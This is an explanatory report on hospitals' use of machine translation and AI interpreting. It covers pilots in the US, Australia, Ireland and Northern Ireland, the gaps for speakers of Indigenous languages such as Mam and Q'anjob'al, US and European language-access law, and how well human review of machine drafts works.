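Between May and August 2024, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians from a large US children's hospital and 20 caregivers, mostly parents, for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*. The caregivers used 11 languages other than English between them. Both groups normally relied on phone interpreters for conversation, and used Google Translate for written text, in emergencies and when phone interpreting failed.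 An intensive care doctor described a family who asked to turn off the interpreter service because they could barely hear it and many answers made no sense. The doctor switched to Google Translate several times. A Pashto-speaking parent whose daughter had severe tooth pain could not get an interpreter and put everything into the app.

Families also use the app where no clinician sees it. One Spanish-speaking caregiver photographs medicine instructions and relies on Google's translation to know how to give the medicine and how many times a day. A Kinyarwanda speaker uses it for forms at the front desk. Even if a hospital forbids its staff to use Google Translate, some of its patients will still depend on it. One Mandarin speaker reported being unable to tell whether the translation was accurate. Many of the caregivers were recruited through clinicians' referrals or a list of people interested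 in research, so they may be better connected than most.

Staff have reasons not to mention the app, since health systems and state medical boards discourage its use. Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 test of Google Translate on discharge instructions, describes its use as "under the table" in Palmer's *Doctors Often Turn to Google Translate to Talk to Patients*. One paediatrician in the 2024 interviews, though, prints Google's translation and hopes that an interpreter can vouch for it. None of these studies measured how often clinicians tell patients that a machine did the translating, or record it in the chart.

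AI tools are also increasingly replacing interpreters in GP surgeries, University of Limerick researchers report in *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care* (MedBound Times). In January 2026 a GP commented on the website of Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that his few experiences with interpreters had all been problematic and that patients used Google Translate themselves. Readers who comment are not a representative sample of GPs, but his complaint resembles the intensive care doctor's. Price also matters. The researchers behind an Australian study reported in InSight+ (2026) that clinicians with access to free interpreters were far more likely to use them.

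Waiting times may soon determine which patients get AI instead of a human interpreter. In a survey of 123 people, three in four health care leaders said they would turn to AI once the wait for an interpreter reached five minutes, according to MultiLingual's *Boostlingo Report Shows Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026). Boostlingo, a language company that sells AI interpreting, ran the survey with a trade publication in April and May 2026. The respondents do not represent the industry, and they reported what they would do, not what they had done.

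A five-minute limit would affect languages very unequally. Metro North Health, which runs hospitals in Queensland, cites an average wait of 36 seconds in another Australian trial of on-demand human interpreters by video and phone. Calls in common languages probably dominate that average, and the wait for a rare language can last hours. The limit would therefore seldom apply to patients who speak Mandarin or Arabic but would almost always apply to those who speak Mam, for whom the software is far worse.

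### Spanish drafts in Los Angeles

At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, roughly 70 percent of patients speak Spanish. Interpreters there used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, which limited them to about four discharges a day. Now staff paste the English text into a program from the start-up Jaide Health, and an interpreter corrects the Spanish draft before the family gets it. According to Haynes, this takes 5 to 10 minutes. The pilot began with summaries of outpatient visits and later added inpatient discharges. All the hospital's interpreters now use the program for written discharge instructions.

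The time saving is plausible, since correcting a good draft is much quicker than typing a translation. There is more reason to doubt the quality figure. Jaide itself calculated that more than 99 percent of the Spanish summaries were "medically acceptable", using feedback from the hospital's interpreters, who knew that a machine had written the drafts and had no professional translations to compare them with. In the Seattle study, even the professional translators' Spanish instructions fell short of 99 percent, so the Los Angeles standard is probably more lenient.

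The figure also describes the drafts, but families read the corrected versions. Haynes gives no count of the errors that remain after a 5-minute check. Jaide has data that could help, because it asks translators to label each edit as style, clarity or a critical error in meaning. Another hospital would learn much more from the number of critical errors per hundred drafts than from the share of drafts that were acceptable.

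### Night shifts in Contra Costa

Contra Costa Health, a county system near San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities, and must support more than a dozen languages. Staff told Haynes about dropped calls, outdated equipment and limited cover at night. Some patients have arrived in the emergency room or in labour speaking languages for which LanguageLine, the system's outside supplier, could not provide an interpreter. The rare languages on the county system's list include Khmu, from Laos, and "Mayan", which is too vague to use for booking an interpreter.

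The county's pilot uses AI tools inside the electronic record system to draft translations, which a person then checks. The tools look promising for leaflets and administrative documents, but the pilot does not address the shortage, so the gaps at night and in rare languages remain. Haynes reports no measurements of time or accuracy.

County policy requires a person to be involved in all direct communication with patients, but clinicians have some discretion in emergencies. For example, they may use the software to share lab results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. This exception makes sense for a Spanish speaker at three in the morning, but it is much riskier for a speaker of a rare language, who may have no interpreter at any hour and for whom the software is least reliable. A rule based only on interpreter availability allows the software in both cases.

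Other Californian organisations use AI for written translation but not for interpreting. Asian Health Services in Oakland, which serves more than 50,000 patients in 14 languages, uses it to translate forms and outreach material, and multilingual staff check everything. Its chief executive, Julia Liou, told Haynes that the tools had improved a lot within a year but that accuracy was still uneven in less common languages. The Health Plan of San Joaquin, an insurer, also has people review every machine draft. It finds rare languages hard to staff because a few members with great needs can cause a sudden, temporary rise in demand.

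### Trials of live interpreting

Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is developing an AI tool with the Australian company Heidi to translate live speech, and is testing it in hospitals and clinics. Lagonsin (2026) reported in June, in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, that the tool will start with ten commonly spoken languages. In the health service's area, 45 percent of patients speak a language other than English at home. Monash Health promises, in its announcement *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, that professional interpreters will still handle complex care and sensitive conversations.

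The announcement contains no results. *Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application* (2026), a poster by Monash Health staff Jedwab, Plecic and Yap, describes a plan to assess usability and accuracy in outpatient appointments. Heidi is helping to evaluate a product it also hopes to sell, so the accuracy figures will be more useful if people outside the partnership can check them.

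In 2024, staff in two emergency departments and in GP practices in Northern Ireland began piloting a handheld device that handles up to 108 languages by voice or text, according to the Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024). As with other products, that figure counts only the languages the device accepts and doesn't measure how well it translates them. BBC News' *Translation tech tackles health language barriers* compares the device's size to a mobile phone. At least 20 practices had one by October, and the pilot was to run until March 2025, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024).

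St James's Hospital in Dublin was still looking for a tool in summer 2026. It wanted one for urgent moments and for short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, gives the hospital's interpreter bookings for 2025 by language:

| Language | Bookings | Share of all bookings |
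|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 1,852 | 19.7% |
| Russian | 1,564 | 16.7% |
| Romanian | 1,456 | 15.5% |
| Portuguese | 1,033 | 11.0% |
| Polish | 690 | 7.4% |
| All others | 2,787 | 29.7% |

A tool that handled only the five named languages would cover 70 percent of bookings, and all five have plenty of digital text. The other 30 percent could involve dozens of languages. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, needed interpreters in 64 languages over 17 months. St James's listed ease of use, quality of medical translation and data protection as essential, and planned to award the contract on cost and functionality. Unless the hospital tests quality in each language, it could choose a product that does well overall but badly for the smallest language groups.

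Live AI interpreting has also spread beyond formal trials. In material published by early 2026, No Barrier listed more than 150 sites in 12 US states, and Opalite listed organisations in more than ten. These are the companies' own figures, and a site may be anything from a large hospital to a small clinic. Haynes reports that Opalite's customers already use it for clinical discussions, although most of the California organisations she interviewed use AI only for written drafts or administrative tasks.

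### Languages the pilots leave out

The Los Angeles test covers Spanish, and the Monash test starts with ten common languages. Starting with these languages makes sense because the software works best in them and many patients benefit. But the results will not apply to the patients for whom interpreters are hardest to find.

In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, health professionals tried Microsoft Translator or a handheld device called Pocketalk in real consultations. The researchers asked them to choose only languages with both speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and to avoid consent discussions and emotionally charged conversations. These limits protected patients, but they also meant that the study could not show what happens when a clinician uses an app with a Mam speaker in labour.

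Jace Norton, a Q'eqchi' interpreter who runs the interpreting company Maya Bridge, doubts that AI will reach these patients soon. He argues in MultiLingual that companies build tools for languages in which they can sell things, and that few Indigenous languages offer such a market. Norton earns his living from human interpreting, and his doubts about speech software in major languages are out of date, since current recognisers handle clearly read Spanish well. His point about demand is stronger, because a hospital that needs a Q'eqchi' interpreter a few times a year gives a software company little reason to record thousands of hours of Q'eqchi' speech.

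Pilots in common languages could still help speakers of rare ones indirectly. If interpreters in Los Angeles spend ten minutes on a discharge instead of two hours, they have more time for conversations, including their half of relay interpreting, though the other half still needs someone who speaks the Indigenous language. This will help only if the hospital puts the time and money it saves back into interpreting, and several people interviewed by Ficerai-Garland and colleagues feared that AI would lead to fewer interpreters.

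### Recorded as Spanish speakers

For many speakers of Indigenous languages, the first failure happens at check-in, when the hospital records the wrong language. In May 2020 doctors in Oakland, California, noticed many COVID-19 cases among the city's roughly 10,000 Maya residents, many of whom speak Mam. Runwal (2022) reports in *For speakers of rare languages, COVID care was a struggle to navigate* that hospitals often misclassified these residents as Spanish speakers. Clinicians and public health officials had not realised how many people needed information in Mam. They then worked with community organisations to produce it and hired more Mam-speaking interpreters and contact tracers.

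Staff sometimes guess a patient's language from her appearance, but patients also ask for Spanish because they know from experience that a Spanish interpreter is the only one they are likely to get. The chart may therefore list the language the patient asked for, even if she doesn't understand it well.

A poster on the website of CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, warns that giving Indigenous-language speakers a Spanish interpreter delays or prevents care. It says that more than a quarter of arriving speakers of these languages know no other language. Its author works for a translation company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the steps he suggests are inexpensive. He suggests that front desks keep cards on which patients can point to their language, including Indigenous ones, and repeat staff training often because receptionists change jobs. Cards help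 only patients who can read the name of their language, so front desks that see many Mayan patients would also need recordings.

A hospital that records a patient's language correctly may still have no interpreter for it. According to a 2023 opinion column in the Daily Emerald, a student newspaper in Oregon, the state had one qualified Mam health care interpreter, although Mam was among the ten languages its courts requested most. Patients described being given a Spanish interpreter, a phone line or nobody. Peter Rohloff, who helped found a health organisation in Guatemala that works in Mayan languages, wrote in The Linguist (2019) that hospitals across the United States contacted him almost weekly looking for speakers.

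Even when a hospital finds an interpreter, the interpreter may speak a different dialect from the patient. In 2020 Próspero Martínez, who interprets Mixe, an Indigenous language of Mexico, took a call from New York for a COVID-19 patient in an Oklahoma hospital. The patient and his family spoke a somewhat different variety of Mixe. Martínez could follow a fair part of the conversation and interpreted what he could because he knew the hospital was struggling to find anyone. Runwal also describes a better response by ten Mixtec interpreters who spoke different varieties. They compiled a shared glossary of COVID-19 terms and recorded the words so that everyone would pronounce them correctly.

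### Fifteen days without an interpreter

The most detailed case in Runwal's article is Eulogia Romero, the mother of the Zapotec interpreter Odilia Romero. In November 2020, aged 69, she spent 15 days in a Los Angeles hospital with severe COVID-19. She speaks Zoogocho Zapotec, a variety with only a few thousand speakers in Mexico and a small group in the United States. She does not understand English and knows very little Spanish. The hospital had no interpreter for her. Her family could not visit, and she was usually too weak to talk to them by phone.

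Before the pandemic, a daughter or grandchild interpreted at her appointments. The ban on visitors removed that help when she was seriously ill. She remembers feeling disoriented and confused, and fearing that she would die. She also felt that the staff cared for her well, and Runwal does not report a medical error. The case shows that a patient can be seriously ill for two weeks without being able to tell anyone in the hospital what she feels or ask what is happening.

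This case did not involve translation software, and Zapotec's small varieties are likely to be among the last languages such software covers. An AI interpreter limited to common languages would not have helped her. One that listed "Zapotec" as a single language might have made things worse, because the name covers more than 50 varieties.

### Q'anjob'al speakers in Illinois

*Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with patient navigators in Illinois. The researchers set out to study Spanish-speaking patients, but some of the people the navigators supported as part of that group turned out to speak Mayan languages, including Q'anjob'al. Some clinics had Q'anjob'al interpreters, while others struggled to find even a Spanish interpreter.

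One navigator, a school liaison from Mexico, said that speakers of Q'anjob'al and other Guatemalan languages struggle because phone interpreters use words they cannot understand. Most of the Spanish interpreters the navigators met came from Mexico. Two other navigators had seen Guatemalan patients settle for Spanish because Spanish interpreters were easier to get. The liaison remembered a student who described his condition as "falling asleep" when she tried to explain seizures to him. Software could translate that phrase correctly and still lead a doctor to ask about tiredness.

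Human interpreting did not always include the safeguards described earlier. At one clinic, interpreters had to translate word for word and could not step in when they noticed a misunderstanding between doctor and patient. This rule removed one of the main advantages human interpreters have over software. A home visitor compensated by reminding patients during the appointment of questions they had mentioned to her beforehand.

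The same home visitor made a flyer for Guatemalan families who could not read well. It had pictures and a QR code that played the information in Q'anjob'al, but many families did not know how to use the code. Norton's company also always adds audio to its translations into Indigenous languages because of low literacy. In Oregon, according to the Daily Emerald, the non-profit Nurturely posts videos voiced by a Mam interpreter in a WhatsApp group that Mam women already use, so they don't have to learn a new tool.

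The navigators were open to AI as a stopgap when no interpreter was available, but one medical student said that AI translation really works only for bilingual people, who can correct it. All 14 had used tools such as ChatGPT or Google Translate at work. Their views on future AI are predictions, because they were reacting to drawn scenarios and not to patients using a tool. None listed a Mayan language among those they speak, so their accounts of Q'anjob'al speakers are second-hand. The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but it cannot show how common they are.

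### Why hospitals record so little harm

The best-known examples of dangerous machine translation come from tests. *Developing Digital Facilitation of Assessments in the Absence of an Interpreter* cites one in which researchers used Google Translate to translate ten medical phrases into 26 languages. Only 57.7 percent of the translations were accurate, and "your child is fitting" became "your child is dead", though no parent received that message. The mistranslations involving blood thinners, feeding tubes and kidney medicines in earlier sections also came from studies, in which someone compared the output with the English before a patient could act on it.

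In a clinic, several things have to happen before anyone can trace an injury to a translation. Someone must know that staff or the patient used software. The text must still exist, and a sentence typed into a phone and then cleared does not. A person who reads both languages must compare the two versions, and somebody must connect the mistake with what happened to the patient, perhaps weeks later and in another hospital. Suppose the first two conditions hold in one case in five, the comparison takes place in one of five such cases, and staff make the connection in half of those. The records would then show

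0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

or 2 percent of the injuries. These shares are invented, but they show how a hospital could have many translation injuries and almost no reports of them. The Ramirez case, in which people misunderstood *intoxicado*, became known through a legal claim and a researcher's conversations with the mother. A patient who takes a double dose because of a mistranslated leaflet may look like one who did not follow instructions.

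Incident forms probably make the problem worse, since they seldom seem to have a place to record whether a patient needed an interpreter, who interpreted or which software staff used. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Haynes's proposal that California's contracts with Medicaid health plans require reports on the use of AI, including the volume, the languages and any incidents. Staff may also hesitate to report using an app that their employer discourages. According to one clinician at Aliados Health, a network of clinics in northern California, whoever signs a machine-translated document is responsible for it.

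Many of the people whom the Illinois navigators support are unlikely to file a complaint with a hospital, even if they discover a translation mistake. They are undocumented, and some families go without a driving licence because they are afraid to be "in the system". The same reluctance hides the harm from missing interpreters. Eulogia Romero's story reached a national magazine, but her daughter runs an organisation that campaigns for Indigenous-language speakers, and few patients have such a relative.

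## What the law requires

In the United States, federal rules require a qualified translator to check machine translations of important medical text, and require hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter for conversations. They don't specifically cover AI interpreters. Since 2025 the federal government has withdrawn much of its other support for language access. Hospitals' duties were still in the official text of the rules in July 2026, and the change the health department announced a few days later concerned a different law.

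### When a person must check the translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination based on national origin and other grounds in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current detailed rule in 2024. It applies to virtually every organisation in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (NHeLP, 2025), a legal advocacy group.

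*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient, "when accuracy is essential", or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". An instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine meets all three conditions, and a notice about free parking meets none. Even a routine appointment reminder needs review if it tells the patient not to eat beforehand, because accuracy is then essential.

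The hospital has to decide which texts are critical. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer who has advised federal and state agencies, told Haynes that the rules clearly require human involvement but do not define "critical." She thinks regulators need to rethink the line between vital and non-vital communication, now that so much care takes place through portals and text messages.

HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health care organisations, explains that bilingual employees do not qualify as translators merely because they call themselves proficient. The rule also defines translators by their proficiency in writing and interpreters by their proficiency in speaking. A hospital that has interpreters correct machine drafts, as Children's Hospital Los Angeles does, therefore needs evidence that they can write both languages well.

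HHS wrote that patients should get a warning about possible errors in text that does not need review. That advice appears only in the letter, which is not binding.

### Spoken interpreting

The letter describes machine translation as automated translation that is "text based". The review requirement therefore does not clearly cover AI interpreters, which take in speech and produce speech, even though most of them translate a written transcript as an intermediate step.

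Another part of the rule fills much of the gap by requiring that a hospital "must offer a qualified interpreter" whenever a patient needs interpreting. Under the definition that HHS quotes, an interpreter must be skilled in both languages, follow professional ethics, and preserve the speaker's tone and emotion. Software might meet the language requirement, but a system that works from a transcript would not preserve tone. The rule also forbids hospitals from relying on staff to communicate with these patients unless those staff are qualified interpreters or qualified bilingual staff, so a nurse who speaks through an app arguably breaks that provision too.

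Haynes concludes that neither federal nor California rules recognise AI as a substitute for a qualified interpreter. She reads the federal position as ruling out AI for clinical, legal and consent conversations but possibly allowing it for administrative ones, such as scheduling.

Patients may refuse the interpreter. If a patient wants a relative to interpret instead, staff must hear the request in private with a qualified interpreter present, the relative must agree, and staff must record it. The rule has no such procedure for a patient who prefers an app. A clerk could therefore ask a Mam speaker in Spanish whether she wants an interpreter and record that she declined, even though she may not have understood the question.

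Emergencies are an exception, at least on paper. HHS gives the example of an ambulance worker who must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. Using machine translation may then be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. The example blurs the department's own distinction between text and speech, since an ambulance worker would probably talk to the patient. A later check requires a saved transcript or recording, which many apps do not keep.

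### One speaker or a million

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. It does not mention language, but the Supreme Court applied it to language in *Lau v. Nichols*, a 1974 case about Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco. The Court relied on a regulation against practices with discriminatory effects and held that the school district had to take reasonable steps to let the pupils take part. Under the federal guidance that followed, an organisation's obligations depended partly on how many speakers of a language it served and how often.

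Section 1557's rule requires reasonable steps for "each individual" with limited English. Officials judging compliance must give substantial weight to how important the communication is to that person. The rule does not list the number of speakers as a factor, though it lets officials consider "other relevant factors". A hospital therefore has to offer an interpreter to a Q'anjob'al speaker, even if she is the only one it sees in ten years, just as it does to a Spanish speaker.

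A hospital can take "reasonable steps" and still fail to find an interpreter. One that called several agencies at three in the morning and found nobody is in a better legal position than one that called a Spanish interpreter and stopped there. HHS accepts relay interpreters who are proficient in two languages other than English, so a Q'anjob'al–Spanish interpreter who speaks no English can qualify. The department also describes attention to dialect and regional expressions as a key part of accuracy.

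Other duties depend on how many people speak a language. The table shows the federal ones alongside three from California, as Haynes lists them. Medi-Cal is the state's Medicaid programme for people with low incomes, and its threshold languages are those with enough speakers among its members.

| Duty | Who benefits | Q'anjob'al speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of a qualified interpreter (federal) | Each patient with limited English | Included |
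| Notices that language help is free (federal) | Speakers of at least the 15 most common languages in the state among people with limited English | Almost certainly left out |
| Free interpreting from Medi-Cal plans | Members who need it | Included |
| Translated documents from Medi-Cal plans | Speakers of threshold languages | Almost certainly left out |
| Bilingual staff and translations at state agencies | Speakers of a language used by at least 5% of the people served | Almost certainly left out |

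HHS suggests using census data to find the 15 languages, but the annual census survey has no category for Q'anjob'al. A patient who speaks it has a right to an interpreter, but the waiting room probably has no poster in her language explaining this.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States (Harvard EELP, *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources*, 2025). It revoked an order by President Clinton that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July 2025, the Department of Justice directed agencies to review their earlier language guidance and withdraw whatever the law did not require (Family Voices, *Summary of US Department of Justice Language Access Guidance*, 2025). In July 2026, the Department of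 Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance to the organisations it funds (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

These steps do not remove a hospital's duties. NHeLP's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the order and the Justice Department's memorandum apply only to federal agencies, and that an executive order cannot overturn a statute. KFF agrees that Section 1557 still applies but says agencies may cut back their own language resources. A small clinic that relied on a federal leaflet in Vietnamese may then have to pay for a translation or use translation software.

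A court decision has also caused confusion about the Section 1557 rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of it, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions, including those on language, remain in force.

Regulations under Title VI used to ban practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. The Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and on July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending liability for effects alone. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. NHeLP objected that the Justice Department's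 rule deprives people with limited English of a way to challenge harmful policies that were not meant to discriminate.

Suppose a clinic buys an AI interpreter that works well in Spanish and badly in Somali. The clinic probably chose it on price, so intent to discriminate would be hard to prove. Under the old Title VI regulations, worse service for Somali speakers could have been a violation even without intent. Now the case would rest mainly on Section 1557's duty to offer a qualified interpreter. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations.

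That duty could still face a challenge, because Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital might argue that if Title VI now covers only intentional discrimination, HHS has no authority to require an interpreter for everyone. The Mississippi court accepted a comparable argument when it found that HHS had read too much into Title IX, the sex discrimination law that Section 1557 also borrows from. The interpreter duty has an older and firmer basis in *Lau*, which tied language to national origin, but the regulation the Supreme Court relied on there was an effects provision of the kind HHS has just removed. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (October 2026) discusses what the change could mean for racial and ethnic health disparities.

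### Enforcement and liability

HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and can require a hospital to change its practice. HHS (2026) announced an agreement in September with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. The agreement shows that the office still pursues communication failures, but because it was a disability case, it is weak evidence of how the office would treat a complaint about Q'anjob'al. Mara Youdelman of NHeLP told Haynes that sharp swings in federal policy have made consistent enforcement difficult. According to Slator, a news site for the language industry, an earlier version of HHS's rules required a qualified translator to review automated translations. The first Trump administration rolled back much of that framework, and the Biden administration restored most of it in 2024.

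Patients have few ways to enforce these rights themselves. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over discriminatory effects. In 2022 it ruled against a deaf and legally blind woman whose physical therapy provider had refused her a sign language interpreter, holding that the Affordable Care Act and similar laws do not allow damages for emotional distress. A patient who spent two weeks in hospital unable to talk to anyone, but recovered, might have little to claim.

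A patient injured by a mistranslation can sue under malpractice law that predates translation software. An unreviewed machine translation would probably help her case, because the hospital would have to explain why it ignored a federal requirement. She would first have to find out that a machine did the translation. The law is less settled on how to divide responsibility among the clinician, the hospital and the vendor. Aliados Health, the California clinic network, is forming a committee partly to clarify this.

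Privacy law applies even if the translation is perfect. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires providers to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient information for them. Haynes reports that Google does not sign one for the free Google Translate app and Apple does not sign one for the translation features of its AirPods. Hospitals can get such contracts for Google's and Microsoft's paid cloud services, but must also configure the services properly. A nurse who types a patient's name and diagnosis into the free Google Translate app may therefore break the law.

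The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, also expects them to identify each patient's language needs and use trained interpreters, and it checks this in its surveys.

### State law

The federal rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, preserves state and local laws that add protections. California's Knox-Keene Act, for example, requires managed care plans to provide free interpreting at all points of care and to monitor their language services.

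A California law, Assembly Bill 3030, took effect in January 2025. When generative AI produces a message to a patient about clinical information, the provider must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. It is unclear whether a translation of a doctor's own words counts as a message produced by AI. If it does, a doctor who checked only the English version of a message sent in Somali would probably not qualify for the exception.

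### England and Ireland

England relies more on guidance. NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care advises against automated online services such as Google Translate because nobody can assure their quality. It predates large language models and makes no exception for review by a translator. The Equality Act 2010 underpins the guidance and still bans indirect discrimination. Even if an organisation does not intend to discriminate, a policy that puts people of one national origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it. On this point English law now protects patients more than Title VI does.

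Ireland's equality law also covers indirect discrimination. As an EU member, Ireland applies the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A patient would therefore know that the voice on the tablet is a machine, but not how well it speaks her language.

### Looser or stricter rules

People who want looser rules point to the shortage of interpreters and the cost of review. Vendors claim AI-assisted work can cut costs by 50 to 70 percent. If a hospital cannot afford to have every page checked, patients may get the page in English, or staff may use an app unofficially. Haynes's interviewees thought unclear rules also kept adoption patchy and confidence low. One possible compromise is to set requirements by risk. Opalite already sorts conversations and documents into low, medium and high risk and sends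 the medium- and high-risk ones for human review, though the company designed the categories itself.

The argument for relaxing review depends heavily on the language. In the Seattle study, sections of the machine's Spanish translations had clinically significant errors no more often than the professionals' did, so there is a case for relaxing review of simple Spanish leaflets. Nearly every section of the machine's Somali translations had such an error. The federal rule treats the two languages the same, and an exemption for every language a product supports would cover both.

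Supporters of stricter rules can point out that the present ones set no minimum accuracy, require no test in each language and do not mention AI interpreters by name. Jeffrey Miller of the Health Plan of San Joaquin fears that if cost and speed become the focus, "quality will not have enough of a voice". He also notes that human interpreters make mistakes, which is a reason to hold humans and AI to the same test. The administration's AI Action Plan prioritizes deregulation and sets no standards for AI translation or interpreting, so federal limits could loosen without any accuracy requirement replacing them.

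## Safeguards and how well they work

A qualified translator who corrects a machine draft can match professional translation in less than half the time, even in some languages that the machine handles badly. Tools that help clinicians judge translations they cannot read catch some errors but miss many. Other safeguards, such as restricting software to certain languages or using recorded phrases, have had little testing. Most of these safeguards depend on people or software that hospitals do not have for Q'anjob'al.

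### Human review in six languages

The main test of human review is *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, which Ryan Brewster and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. In December 2024 they used ChatGPT-4o to translate 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from discharge instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had typed themselves. Translators at LanguageLine corrected these drafts, while other translators at the company worked from the English alone. Twelve linguists from another company, 16 doctors and nurses, and 14 family caregivers then scored the raw, corrected and professional versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

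The table shows how the raw and corrected drafts rated against the professional translations, and how long the translators took per passage.

| Language | Raw draft | Corrected draft | Minutes to correct | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
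| Somali | Much worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |

In Armenian, the raw drafts averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the corrected drafts 3.9 and the professional translations 3.6. Across all six languages, raters preferred the corrected version 46.5 percent of the time and the professional one 28.4 percent.

All three groups of raters scored meaning, the severity of errors and overall quality, but only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency. The corrected Somali drafts fell short of the professional translations only on adequacy and fluency. On meaning, they scored 4.0 against the professionals' 3.9. Linguists may notice missing details and clumsy grammar that matter less to a parent or a nurse. The Somali correctors may also have worked too fast, since they spent under four minutes on each draft, although these drafts were among the worst in the study.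 The Armenian correctors, whose drafts were also poor, spent 11 minutes on each. This was nearly as long as a fresh translation took, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results come from 20 short texts, and raters agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian. The main results are also averages, which can hide a rare dangerous error.

It is hard to judge reviewers by how many corrections they make. Experts who revised machine-translated medical text for *HealMed* changed 1.0 percent of the words in Spanish, 9.1 percent in Thai and 12.1 percent in German, where the figure includes formatting fixes. The researchers warn that some reviewers correct more readily than others. A low figure could mean a good draft or a lenient reviewer. A hospital could test its reviewers by planting known errors in practice texts and counting how many they find.

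### How many errors get past a reviewer

Nobody seems to have measured what share of dangerous errors reviewers of medical translations catch. An invented figure still shows why the quality of the draft matters. If a share e of sections contains a clinically significant error and the reviewer catches a share c of the faulty sections, the share still faulty afterwards is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the faulty sections. At the error rates Martos and colleagues found in Seattle, review would reduce the share of faulty sections from 7 to 1.4 percent in Spanish and from 92 to about 18 percent in Somali. Reviewed Somali would still have a larger share of faulty sections than unreviewed Spanish. If errors occurred independently, a reviewed letter of four sections would have about a 5 percent chance of containing a faulty section in Spanish and a 56 percent chance in Somali.

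The reviewer would have to catch 92 percent of the faulty sections in the Somali machine translations to bring their error rate down to that of unreviewed Spanish ones. Catching 86 percent would match the professional Somali translators, who left errors in 13 percent of sections.

This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally good in every language, which may not be true. A reviewer may stay alert when a draft is full of nonsense, or translate the passage afresh, but become careless after forty good pages of Spanish. The scores for corrected Somali in Brewster and colleagues' study suggest that a careful reviewer working from a newer model's draft can do better than the calculation implies. A rule that requires only that a person check the text treats Spanish and Somali the same.

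### Sending only the riskiest text to a reviewer

A hospital with few reviewers could use software to pick out the translations most likely to be wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this approach on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. About 7 percent contained a major error. Reviewing the fifth ranked riskiest by the software would have caught 67 percent of these errors when the ranking used back-translation, and 71 percent when it relied mainly on how unfamiliar the source text was. Combining the methods added little because they caught mostly the same errors. About three in four of the flagged translations had no major error.

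The texts were not medical, and the researchers had deliberately included a high share of risky items, which made the errors easier to rank. The method also depends on most of the translations being good. Of 100 Spanish sections like those in Seattle, seven would be faulty, and a reviewer with time for 20 could in principle see them all. Of 100 Somali sections, 92 would be faulty, so the same reviewer would leave at least 72 uncorrected, however well the software ranked them.

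### Checks by clinicians who cannot read the output

*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) found that clinicians already cope by translating the machine's output back into English, using gestures and testing whether the patient has understood. Few clinicians have learned to judge machine translation. In a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, a third had used it at work, most of them in health and social care, and formal training was uncommon (cited in Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*).

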